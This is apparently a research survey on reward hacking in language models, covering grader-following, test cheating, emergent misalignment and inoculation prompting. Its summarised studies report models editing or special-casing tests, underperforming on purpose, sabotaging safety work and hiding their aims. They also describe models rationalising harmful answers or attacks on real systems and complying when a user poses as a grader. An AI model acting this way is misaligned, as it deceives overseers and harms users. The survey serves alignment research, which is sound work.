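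A model that thinks about the grader and then ignores it is therefore metagaming without seeking reward. If the prompt describes the grader, a model can also seek reward without metagaming. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Researchers can find metagaming by reading a model's reasoning, whereas the grader gap also detects beliefs that a model acts on without writing down.

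Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments during this part of the run. This counts against the claim that recognisable errors drove the rise, because the model apparently earned little reward by cheating. But the figure includes only the cases that somebody noticed, and it leaves out recognisable errors that involve no cheating, such as when a hidden test rejects a correct program for using an unexpected format. Even a few errors are enough to make following the grader earn more total reward, though it is unclear how small a difference can change a model's goals.

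Thinking about the grader can also help when every reward is correct. Suppose a task asks for a program that sorts records, and the hidden tests check that records with equal values keep their original order. A model that considers what the tests will probably check will handle this case more often and will deserve the reward. Højmark and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to favour such thinking under almost any reward function, with or without errors. On this view, correct rewards could teach a model to track its grader, and training would not determine whether the model follows the grader or the user when the two later disagree.

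A more direct test would train three copies of one model on the same tasks. Two copies would get the same number of wrong rewards, but one would be able to recognise the errors and the other would share the false beliefs behind them. The third would get only correct rewards. If the argument is right, the copy that can recognise the errors should end up with the largest grader gap. Højmark and colleagues did not run this experiment, but they suggest that a sudden rise in the gap during training could warn developers that the grader is rewarding something the model sees as unintended.

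Later safety training may reverse some of the change. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming on the task about falsifying reports fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for its behaviour or had stopped writing down the old ones. On a task where an AI was asked to fix software that could not be fixed, metagaming hardly fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where a high score would block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance also became more common.

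### Behaviour outside graded settings

The most detailed criticism of this research is *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, by nostalgebraist (2026), a pseudonymous writer on language models. He accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and thinks Højmark and colleagues arguably provide evidence that models put those wishes above what their developers intend. But he doesn't think the finding describes how the same models behave in ordinary use. He says that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model he works with almost every day, doesn't cheat on the work he gives it, although it cheated so often in METR's tests that METR could not give it a meaningful score.

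His explanation is that models behave differently when a task looks as though someone will grade it. He compares them to a student who writes exam answers to fit the marking scheme and later works normally in a job. In his own trials, which he stresses are anecdotal, Claude models that received a numerical score pursued it single-mindedly and found solutions that satisfied the scoring rules literally. When he gave them the same rules as a description of what he wanted, with no score, the results were much closer to his intentions.

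He also distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward from reflexes that past reward trained into the model. A reflex continues even after the reason for it disappears. Claude Fable 5, for example, can agree that a reader dislikes its mannerisms, explain why, and keep using them. He thinks most of the faults users see every day are reflexes. The grader gap measures flexible pursuit of reward, because it depends on the model's behaviour changing when its belief about the grader changes.

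Much of this is compatible with Højmark and colleagues' account. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular set of tasks, and they chose coding partly because coding tasks often involve obvious grading. Their tasks were mostly short, and the rising trend comes from a single training run. A large grader gap on such tasks is therefore weak evidence about how a model behaves in a long conversation with no sign of grading.

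nostalgebraist criticises the definition of metagaming more harshly, objecting that a prompt doesn't mark where its "narrative" ends. Two people might write almost the same prompt, one thinking of grading as outside the task and the other expecting the model to consider how it will be assessed. To work out which of them wrote the prompt, the model has to think about the author, which already counts as metagaming. One of the two metagaming researchers replied that the concept is loose and could be improved, but that some cases are clear, such as a model that decides not to cheat because a monitor might be watching. The researcher also thought nostalgebraist relied too heavily on his own experience, since other users regularly see reward hacking in everyday coding.

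Another commenter offered a different explanation for the good behaviour. Companies probably also train models on realistic conversations, with graders that apply long and varied criteria. A model can't easily guess what such a grader will reward, so its best strategy may be to do what the user wants. If so, reinforcement learning could produce both the helpful behaviour and the cheating, depending on how well the model can predict its grader's mistakes.

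## Coding tasks whose tests can be passed without solving them

A test suite is easier to predict than most graders. The tests check only part of what a programming task asks for, and a model that can read or edit them can often pass without doing the work. It might write code that checks for the test inputs and returns the expected results, or it might change the tests. The model can tell from its own code that the program doesn't do its job. It doesn't have to guess a rater's opinion, and it is unlikely to share a mistake with the grader.

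METR's questioning of o3 showed that a fully trained model can recognise that it is cheating. To find out what rewarding cheating teaches a model, researchers have to follow it through training as it learns to cheat.

### A model that learned to cheat on Anthropic's training tasks

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic told a pretrained model about several ways to cheat on tests, either by training it on invented documents that described them or by mentioning them in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from the training of Anthropic's Claude models, choosing tasks on which they knew the cheats would work. The model learned to cheat. Because the researchers had told it about the cheats, it could almost certainly recognise the errors in its rewards.

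As the model learned to cheat, it also began to do worse on tests of its general conduct, even though the training rewarded no other kind of misbehaviour. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its answers about hiding its real aims behind a friendly reply. It cooperated with people who had malicious purposes. When it worked as a coding agent on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Researchers call this spread from narrow to general misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

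Pursuing high scores explains only some of these results. A model with that aim might sabotage a tool for catching cheats, because the tool could reduce its reward later. But it gains no reward by forming hostile aims in response to a friendly question. That result looks more like a model that has come to see itself as a cheat and behaves like one in other situations. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, attribute this spread to an association models already have between reward hacking and misalignment.

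The simplest remedy was to prevent the model from cheating. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats but left it misaligned when it worked as an agent, so the researchers had to use a wider variety of safety training. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried leaving the cheating and its reward in place but changing the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable. The model then cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment on the other tests was 75–90% lower.

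The researchers selected tasks with known flaws and taught the model how to exploit them, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often ordinary training would end this way. It also had no comparison model that received as many wrong rewards but could not recognise them. The change of prompt does allow a comparison between two models that did the same thing for the same reward but learned different lessons from it.

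### Giving permission to cheat

Researchers call this last remedy inoculation prompting. Two teams developed it at the same time, using a simpler kind of training in which a model imitates example answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2-7B, a small model, on solutions to short Python problems. Every solution passed only the one test shown in the problem. The researchers kept two further tests hidden to check whether the trained model's own solutions worked.

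The model learned to cheat when trained in the usual way. In the inoculated version, the researchers added an instruction to each training prompt to write code that would pass the given test and fail on other inputs, but left the solutions unchanged. When they later removed the instruction, this model cheated less and solved more problems than the one trained in the usual way. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also solved more than it had before training, although every training example was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the examples.

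Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a paper with the same main title, propose an explanation. Training adjusts a model until the example answers become likely. If the prompt already asks for a behaviour, answers that show it are more likely from the start, so training adjusts the model less. They suggest that this makes the model less likely to adopt the behaviour in general.

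In one experiment, researchers trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it picked up both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals. When they added an instruction about capitals instead, the model later answered without capitals, though still often in Spanish.

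The same method reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow examples makes a model misbehave more widely. Tan and colleagues trained models on three sets of such examples: code with security flaws, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art, music and literature. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour in all three cases, though the models still learned the behaviour in the examples. The third set is surprising because a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, for example, is harmless. Tan and colleagues suggest that models nonetheless perceive such answers as malicious, and that the added sentence accounts for the malice.

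Permission changes what the designers appear to intend in an episode. If the prompt asks only for code that passes one test, the model has no evidence that its reward for such code is wrong. Following the instructions produces the same program as following the grader, so the reward doesn't favour the grader over the instructions. The same program and reward can therefore teach different things, depending on whether the model interprets the program as forbidden.

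Some of the evidence supports this reading. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as a request not to write C#, helped far less, so the benefit doesn't come simply from using different prompts in training and in use. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo that closely resembled a successful instruction but didn't mention flawed code did not prevent misalignment.

They also tested whether a phrase's meaning mattered by giving it a new one. They first trained a model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice", then trained it on Spanish answers written in capitals. Telling the model it was Bob during this second stage worked about as well as explicitly telling it to speak Spanish. Telling it that it was Alice had a weaker effect than mentioning capitals, and they couldn't explain why.

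### Permission that the model believes but doesn't use

If what a model learns depends on how it views cheating, then teaching it beforehand that cheating is acceptable should also protect it. Jose and Stastny tested this by adding invented documents to a model's earlier training. The documents presented reward hacking as acceptable. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks where it could cheat, without giving permission in the prompt.

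The documents seemed to have worked, since the model described reward hacking favourably and was more approving of its own cheating. But it still became strongly misaligned once it had learned to cheat. Inoculation prompting prevented the misalignment in the same setting.

Jose and Stastny found that documents could steer later learning when they introduced a new association, but had unpredictable effects when they had to override an old one. A model can apparently describe cheating as acceptable while the older link between cheating and bad character still shapes what it learns. Højmark and colleagues had a similar problem with models that answered questions about their grader correctly but ignored the answers while coding. At least at the scale of these experiments, what a model says it believes is a poor guide to what it learns.

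Other findings suggest that an inoculation prompt works partly for reasons unrelated to permission. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well. A model is unlikely to interpret one as more permissive than the other. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work in which Riché and Warncke attribute part of the effect to using any fixed prompt during training. It also cites a finding that sentences structured like an inoculation prompt can trigger misalignment even when they mean the opposite.

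Wichers and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, choosing the prompt that most often produces the unwanted behaviour before training. Across their experiments, the correlation between how often a prompt did this and its later success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. But the requests to cheat had no effect on the untrained Qwen-2 model, so the rule could not rank them, even though they protected the model when used in training.

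The protection also has limits. Preliminary results suggested that it weakened with longer training. One inoculated model from the Qwen 2.5 family became more willing to cheat when asked to and to follow harmful instructions. Tan and colleagues found that a short system prompt about code security could bring back misaligned answers in a model inoculated against them. A developer also has to know about a bad behaviour to permit it, so the method can't cover cheats that nobody has anticipated.

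Neither team used reinforcement learning, where a model has to discover the cheats that earn reward, and permission to cheat may help it find them sooner. MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that inoculation can prevent the wider misalignment in reinforcement learning. Its effect on the cheating itself is less clear, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that it gives only partial protection against reward hacking in that setting.

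### Cheating learned from honest answers

Inoculation adds permission to the prompt and trains on dishonest answers. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) did roughly the reverse. They prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to cheat on coding problems that included an incorrect test, which a program could pass only by treating that case specially. They kept only the answers that did not cheat, then trained the model on them with the encouragement removed from the prompt.

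Every answer in the training set was honest, and no recognisable error rewarded the model for cheating. The model still cheated more after training, even on problems from the same source. A model can therefore learn to cheat even when its training doesn't reward cheating.

The most likely cause is the reasoning that came with the answers. Azarbal and colleagues found that half of the reasoning texts in the training set mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test as wrong. A model trained on these texts learned to reason about the tests before writing an honest program, but on new problems the same kind of reasoning sometimes ended in cheating.

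Readers of the post suggested simpler explanations, including that the filter, another language model, had let some cheats through. The training set had only 146 answers, so Azarbal could read many of them herself. She found and removed two or three cheats that the filter had missed. The effect had also appeared in an earlier version of the experiment, in which the model chose between two ready-made programs, so nobody had to judge what counted as cheating.

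Another reader pointed out that discarding answers that cheated might leave mainly problems on which cheating didn't come naturally. A model might then learn to talk about cheating on problems where it couldn't easily cheat. Azarbal replied that the team had sampled ten answers per problem and selected an honest one, so problems with fairly high rates of cheating often stayed in the dataset. This reduces the selection effect but may not remove it.

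The outcome also depended on how much the model cheated initially. The same training data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which both started with high rates of cheating. But every model ended up cheating more than one trained with prompts that still encouraged cheating. The honest endings may reduce cheating while the test-focused reasoning increases it. In a model that already thinks about cheating often, the reasoning would add little, so the honest endings would have more effect.

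Turner sees the result as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever processing led up to it. One commenter agreed only in part, arguing that training on written-out reasoning obviously makes that text more likely but doesn't necessarily strengthen the hidden computation behind an answer, because the network may learn an easier way to produce the same words. Training on the answers without the reasoning would help separate these claims. Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable, but the original experiment did not include it.

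The reasoning in the experiment came from a prompt that encouraged cheating, which ordinary training does not include, so the experiment does not show that correct rewards usually make models cheat. But a model in reinforcement learning may consider a cheat unprompted, reject it, and earn a deserved reward for an honest program. Training would then reinforce thinking about cheats as well as writing the honest program. This is one way o3 could have come to think more about its graders while successful cheating remained very rare.

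In later work, Azarbal and a larger team reversed the method. They generated answers under prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, paired those answers with prompts that were more tolerant of it, and reinforced the model on the pairs. According to Tan and colleagues, this can make a model exploit flawed rewards less during reinforcement learning. It doesn't require a better grader, because the model learns to behave well even when the prompt allows misbehaviour.

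### Rewarding a model for breaking its own rules

Permission to cheat given in a prompt applies to one episode. Companies also train models to follow standing rules, some of which forbid cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) examines what happens when later rewards contradict such rules.

Researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, a small openly available OpenAI model, on a constitution with rules to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. Other rules were to prefer America and certain cheeses, which made it easy to check whether the training had worked. One version of the constitution gave no justification for the rules, one justified them by the fact that the constitution assigned them, and one derived them from America's interests. After this character training, the models nearly always chose the approved cheese and the American company.

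The researchers then trained the original model and the second and third versions on programming tasks with exploitable tests. They measured cheating with ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks whose tests contradict the task description. No correct program can pass these tests, so every pass involves cheating. The model also has instructions to stop and report any test that looks wrong.

On one part of this benchmark, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, despite the rule against it. Khursheed and colleagues also ran a control in which these two models trained on bug-fixing tasks whose tests they could not alter. The table compares the results with a measure of lying, in which someone pressures the model to say something it believes is false.

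| Measure and constitution | Before | After training with protected tests | After training with exploitable tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, assigned rules | 0.5% | 0.5% | 52% |
| Cheating, rules based on America's interests | below 6.4% | 6.4% | 13% |
| Lying, assigned rules | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.4% |
| Lying, rules based on America's interests | 18.2% | 22.7% | 20.0% |

Programming practice alone did not produce much cheating, which suggests that the exploitable tests caused the cheating. But most of the increase in lying also appeared in the control, so it can't all be due to the model being rewarded for cheating. Each control was a single training run on different tasks, and small differences between the columns may be chance.

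The clearest conflict with MacDiarmid and colleagues' result is over emergent misalignment. Khursheed and colleagues asked each model eight open questions 25 times, and after any of the training, at most 0.5% of answers were extreme, such as supporting AI supremacy. If doing something they took to be forbidden made models misaligned, these models should have been especially vulnerable, because they had just learned a rule against gaming evaluations.

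Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. MacDiarmid and colleagues began with a pretrained model and told it about the cheats. Khursheed and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, which had already been through OpenAI's safety training and found the cheats for itself. They also trained only a small set of added weights, for 50 steps. Their tasks came from *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment in an RL-only setting*, an earlier study by Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt that, judging by its title, had a similar outcome. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

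Some effects of the character training persisted outside programming. In another test, each prompt describes a grading method that is easy to exploit. One prompt asked for a guide to phone battery problems and promised a higher rating for more distinct solutions. The original model, which had none of the new training, listed 66 fixes, at least two of them identical, and explained why the guide would score well. Even after learning to cheat on code, the character-trained models exploited such prompts only about half as often as the original model did. The cheating was therefore partly specific to programming, as we would expect from a model with a narrow exception to its rules.

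Rewarding the model for following the constitution while also training it on the exploitable tasks did not reduce cheating on code. The constitution rewards came from short conversations, some about not gaming a metric, and what the model learned from them did not carry over to work with files and tools.

### Finding a reason to break the rule

In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues deliberately rewarded the models for answering harmful requests, but only when the request was rewritten as a maths problem. The original model's rate of seriously harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps of training. The character-trained models' rate had reached 60% by then, but after 120 steps it was close to the original model's. Removing the rule against harm from the constitution made no difference to this delay.

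The models' reasoning differed more than their answers did. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules did not apply. For example, one called an improvised blade "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. The character-trained models had retained their rules but learned to interpret them more narrowly, just as a model repeatedly rewarded for invented quotations might learn to treat them as allowed in a summary.

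This may also help explain why the cheating models did not become more broadly misaligned, because a model that persuades itself that a rule doesn't cover the case has in effect given itself permission. This explanation is speculative, since the researchers counted these arguments for harmful requests, not for programming. The researchers suggest that training against known rules may have contributed to recent incidents, including one in which a Claude model justified continuing to attack real computer systems by arguing that they were simulated.

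A smaller experiment in the same study comes closest to teaching a model to follow its grader openly. Training rewarded harmful answers only when the request began with a paragraph in which the user claimed to be one of the model's graders and to mark down cautious or partial answers. After training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 96% of new requests with the paragraph and to fewer than 1% without it. In 94% of those harmful answers, the model cited the grader's preference in its reasoning as grounds to comply.

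The model had treated the maths wording as a mere signal, but the meaning of this paragraph seems to have mattered. A paraphrase that avoided the original key words also produced harmful answers, while versions that denied the user was a grader had less effect. However, the researchers had put the grader's wishes in the prompt and tied the reward to them in a single training run. The experiment therefore shows that reward can make a model treat its grader's wishes as a reason, but not that a model would arrive at that reason without being told about the grader.

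### Tests that the model never sees

Some faulty tests give a model nothing to exploit knowingly. Many programming tasks hide the tests until the model has finished, so it can't check its work against them or edit them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, examined such errors in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks taken from open-source software. Each task pairs a reported problem with the tests the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

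Zhang and colleagues used two families of AI models to look for tests that reject correct solutions. They counted a test as faulty only if it failed an actual alternative fix that followed the problem report. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% had at least one faulty test. Some of these tests relied on a private function not mentioned in the report, and others required an exact sentence. Two of the authors checked 45 of the flagged requirements without seeing the verdicts and agreed that 33 could not be worked out from the report or the existing code.

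These errors don't fit neatly into either main class. A model that writes a correct fix doesn't know that a hidden test will reject it, because it lacks the information, not because it makes the same mistake as the test. One task required a warning that a feature would soon disappear but didn't specify the wording. All eight of the model's attempts in one round added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the project's own sentence, and four others failed only because they phrased it differently. Training therefore favoured the project's sentence over equally good ones.

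In that group, training taught the model to match a detail that the grader happened to require. Nobody tested whether the model had remembered the project's sentence or produced it by chance. If a more knowledgeable model recognised that hidden tests usually come from the project's real fix, it could try to recall that fix instead of working out its own. The same faulty test would then reward it for predicting what the grader checks.

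Many of the faulty tests had almost no effect on training. Tasks that the model never solved before training were the most likely to have a faulty test, but the model learns nothing from a task when all its attempts fail. Discarding these tasks, as developers often do, therefore removes errors that had little effect and keeps the faulty tests on tasks the model sometimes solves. In Zhang and colleagues' main training set, tasks that had a faulty test but were sometimes solved made up 16.6% of the total and supplied 19.5% of the groups of attempts the model could learn from.

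To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters on sets of 512 tasks, matched for difficulty. Models trained on checked tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two outside benchmarks than models trained on unchecked ones. These scores measure only how often a model solves problems, so they can't show whether the faulty tests made it more inclined to follow a grader.

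Their evidence about the opposite error, wrong programs that pass, is more revealing. At least a quarter of the distinct passing solutions from the untrained model were wrong, usually because they broke something else in the software that no test checked. The researchers wrote extra tests for some tasks to catch some of these mistakes. On those tasks, the extra tests rejected about 19% of the passing solutions from models trained without them, and this share stayed roughly the same throughout training. The models had received many undeserved rewards but showed no sign of learning to get more of them.

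Khursheed and colleagues' models, by contrast, became much more likely to cheat within 50 steps of training on exploitable tests. This difference is what we would expect if a model can target an error only when it can tell where the error lies. But the two studies used different models and tasks. Zhang and colleagues also based their extra tests on mistakes the model made before training, so those tests could have missed new kinds of mistake it learned during training.

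## Fine-tuning on wrong answers that are obvious, subtle or beyond the model's knowledge

Supervised fine-tuning allows a more controlled comparison of errors a model can and cannot recognise, because researchers choose the answers the model is trained to repeat. They can use only wrong answers and vary how easily the model can recognise the mistakes.

These experiments can test whether a wrong answer changes a model more widely when the model can tell that it is wrong. They train on example answers instead of rewards and involve no grader, so they can't show whether a model has learned to follow one. Fine-tuning also strengthens every answer in the set, so a mistake the model would never make on its own can have a large effect here and none in reinforcement learning.

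### Insecure code, with and without a reason

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in an experiment of this kind. They finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the users had not requested and the answers did not disclose. According to Dubiński, Betley and colleagues in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) puts the rate of misaligned answers on unrelated tasks at about 20%, up from 0%.

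Betley's team also trained two control models, and neither became broadly misaligned. One learned from secure code. The other learned from the same flawed answers, but the users in its training data had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as examples for a security course. The team suggested that a request like this explains the flawed code without assuming bad intentions.

A capable model could spot the flaws in both cases, so recognising bad code can't be enough to cause the wider change. The flaws also have to go against what the user wants. Inoculation prompting relies on the same contrast, but it adds one fixed instruction, whereas these users each gave their own reason.

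Stating a teaching purpose in the training data protects some models less well than it first seemed. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for teaching and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. When they added a note about preparing class materials to the same questions, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, and GPT-4o reached only 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, the stated purpose seems to have confined the misalignment to requests that resembled the training data.

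### Obvious and subtle mistakes in advice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared fine-tuning on obviously and subtly wrong answers. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, and prompted a model for a correct, an obviously incorrect and a subtly incorrect answer to each. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked them 44 unrelated questions, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed malice or promoted something illegal or unethical.

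Fine-tuning on either obviously or subtly wrong advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and correct advice did not. The subtle mistakes caused more misalignment on average, but Wang and colleagues, who plot three runs of each model, describe the difference only as slight.

If subtle mistakes were harder for the model to recognise, this result would count against the idea that recognition causes the change. But the difference may come partly from the scoring. The graders treated absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and the researchers replaced them with new ones. Models trained on obvious mistakes gave more of these answers, so the scoring left out more of their misbehaviour.

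GPT-4o could probably also recognise the subtle mistakes as errors. In one example, a user gets nosebleeds after sitting in a sauna. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna. The subtly wrong one recommends a daily low-dose aspirin beforehand, because thinner blood will supposedly keep the vessels from bursting. A worried reader might believe this, but a model trained on a great deal of medical text can probably recognise that aspirin makes bleeding worse. A model had also written the mistakes on request, and a model that can do this for subtle errors can usually give the right answer too.

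So "subtle" describes what a human reader would notice. In a system trained on human ratings, the model could recognise both kinds of error, but raters would be more likely to miss the subtle kind. The experiment suggests that mistakes people overlook can misalign a model about as much as blatant ones. It does not test mistakes that the model would also make.

### Learning to be a bad character

Wang and colleagues also looked for an explanation in GPT-4o's internal activity, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into many separate features. They searched for features that became more active after training on wrong advice. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and decreasing it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

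Before any finetuning, turning up this feature also made every set of incorrect advice more likely and nearly every set of correct advice less likely. Training can therefore fit the wrong answers partly by making the model act more like such a character. The character has other habits too, which would explain why training on bad advice about cars leads the model to suggest robbing a bank. This explanation doesn't involve a grader, and it fits the possibility that a wrong reward changes how the model sees itself.

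In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate advice or insecure code. Misalignment rose in several subjects, and rose more in a version without safety training. Before training, the model often referred to its role as ChatGPT in its reasoning. Afterwards it sometimes mentioned other characters, including a "bad boy persona". These results are evidence that misalignment can spread without the model copying example answers. But the grader rewarded mistakes throughout, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of occasional errors, and it didn't compare obvious mistakes with subtle ones.

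Most real training data are correct, so it matters what proportion of answers must be wrong to produce the effect. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was incorrect, but for code it appeared only once 75% was insecure. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), which measured dishonesty instead of malice, reports some dishonesty when just 1% of the training examples were misaligned.

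Standard questions can also miss this misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. With up to 90% code in the mix, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions. But with 20% code, a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string raised the rate to 22.3%. The model had learned something like a narrow exception to its normal behaviour, and within that exception it gave answers far worse than anything in the training set.

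### Sorting wrong answers by the model's disbelief

Measuring what the model believed before training would be a better test than judging how subtle a mistake looks. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) measured this for wrong answers that contained nothing harmful. The researchers had a model write wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then asked it three times to make each answer more wrong. Another model rated the results from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted them into five levels of wrongness.

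They finetuned Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model, on each level separately. To measure its beliefs, they gave it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the true answer and to wrong answers from each level. They also used a probe trained to detect truthfulness. They tested for misalignment with Betley's questions and a second set from the UK's AI Security Institute.

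The more strongly the model had disbelieved the wrong answers before training on them, the more misaligned it became. In arithmetic, the mildest errors led to 4% misaligned answers and the worst to more than 60%. The correlation between disbelief and misalignment was above 0.8 in every subject on Betley's questions and above 0.7 on the other set of questions. The models kept most of their general ability, so overall damage to them doesn't explain the misalignment.

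After training, the models wrote answers as wrong as the ones they had learned from. But when they chose from a list, they still assigned more probability to the true answer. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that misalignment comes from this inconsistency between what a model writes and what it otherwise treats as true.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite, with subtler mistakes doing slightly more harm. One possible reason for the difference is that bad medical advice can hurt someone however subtle it is, so both the obvious and the subtle versions suggest ill will. A wrong cooking time suggests much less ill will, so any effect would have to come mainly from the falsehood itself.

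However, the levels differ in absurdity as well as in how unlikely the model rates the answers. In the examples, a mildly wrong answer places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. A capable model can recognise both as false, but the second is also absurd, and training on absurd answers might teach a model to play a joker or a troll. This part of the study therefore shows that the degree of wrongness has an effect among mistakes the model could mostly recognise.

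Studies disagree somewhat about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models, mainly in families with more than 200 billion parameters, and found that stopping training early avoided it in most cases. Qwen3.6-27B is far smaller, but Wang and colleagues cite work in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Training data and length of training probably matter as much as model size.

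### One false fact, taught in two ways

In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues avoided absurd claims by changing one fact at a time. For example, they taught the model that Britain had voted to stay in the European Union in 2016, or that Germany's parliament had rejected a law to legalise cannabis. For each fact, they had a model generate two sets of false answers under different instructions, then removed the instructions before training.

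| | Instructed version | Immersive version |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model writing the answers | Answer incorrectly, based on the false claim, and never admit that it is false | Here is a world in which the claim is true, and you know it to be true |
| Belief after training | Often still favours the truth | Mostly favours the false claim |
| Misalignment | Higher for 11 of 12 facts | Lower for 11 of 12 facts |

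They then measured how much of the original belief was left:

surviving belief = (average probe score for true statements − average for false ones) ÷ standard deviation on unrelated statements

Suppose true statements about the referendum score 1.5 on average, false ones score 0.5, and scores on unrelated statements have a standard deviation of 0.5. The surviving belief is then (1.5 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2, so the model still clearly represents the truth. A value below zero would mean the false claim has replaced the true one.

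In the instructed version, misalignment rose with surviving belief. The correlation across the facts was 0.96 on Betley's questions and 0.77 on the other set. The exception was the Pluto model, which was more misaligned than its belief predicted. All the models stated the false claim when asked, so their answers on the subject could not distinguish them.

A model can fit such answers either by coming to treat them as true or by taking on the character of a speaker who says false things. The immersive answers made the first easier. After training on them, most of the models agreed with the false label, as in a shared error, and they were less misaligned. Of the results in these experiments, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that shared errors leave a model's goals mostly unchanged.

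One weakness of the comparison is that a model playing a liar wrote the instructed answers. Finetuning might pass on the character that the original prompt requested, a concern Wang and colleagues raise about emergent misalignment research in general. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that a simple program could tell the two versions apart by their words 89% of the time, but only 60% of the time on a fact it had not trained on. So no obvious choice of words marks the lying version across facts, though a language model may detect subtler signs. Misalignment also rose faster in the instructed version at the same level of surviving belief, so belief can't be the whole explanation.

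The study also has no results for mistakes that were beyond the model's knowledge from the start. The researchers began with 20 facts but dropped the ones the model did not already believe, which were all events after its training data ended. Fine-tuning on false versions of those facts would have supplied the comparison. If the argument about recognisable errors is right, a false account of an event the model has never heard of should cause little misalignment.

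### A test in which knowing made little difference

In *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) report results that fit the argument less well. They asked Qwen 2.5 32B to read blog posts, guess each author's gender and explain its reasoning. The model was wrong 29% of the time. They trained one copy on the correct guesses and another on the wrong ones, then tested both for dishonesty on unrelated subjects.

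The two copies changed in nearly the same way. On 90 questions about topics that the Chinese government censors, training reduced the government's framing by about 14 points whether the guesses were true or false. The researchers also took 284 correct guesses and reversed only the final line, so that, for example, the reasoning pointed to a woman but the answer was "male". Neither this change nor training with rewards made a clear difference.

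Africa and Pfau then looked for mistakes the model might have recognised. They collected 34 persuasive but false answers. For these, a probe applied before the model began to reason identified the right gender 74% of the time. Training on these answers made the model somewhat more dishonest about censored topics but not on a test of lying under pressure. They conclude that a gap between what a model knows and what it says is not enough to produce general dishonesty.

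Guessing a stranger's gender is a weak example of knowing, since a random guess would be right half the time. The dataset also had only 34 answers, compared with 1,672 questions at each level in *Knowingly Wrong*, where mild errors still had little effect. The reversed answers are harder to dismiss, because the contradiction was plain in the text. A model may have to be sure that a statement is false before repeating it affects anything else, but no one has tested this by varying certainty within one task.

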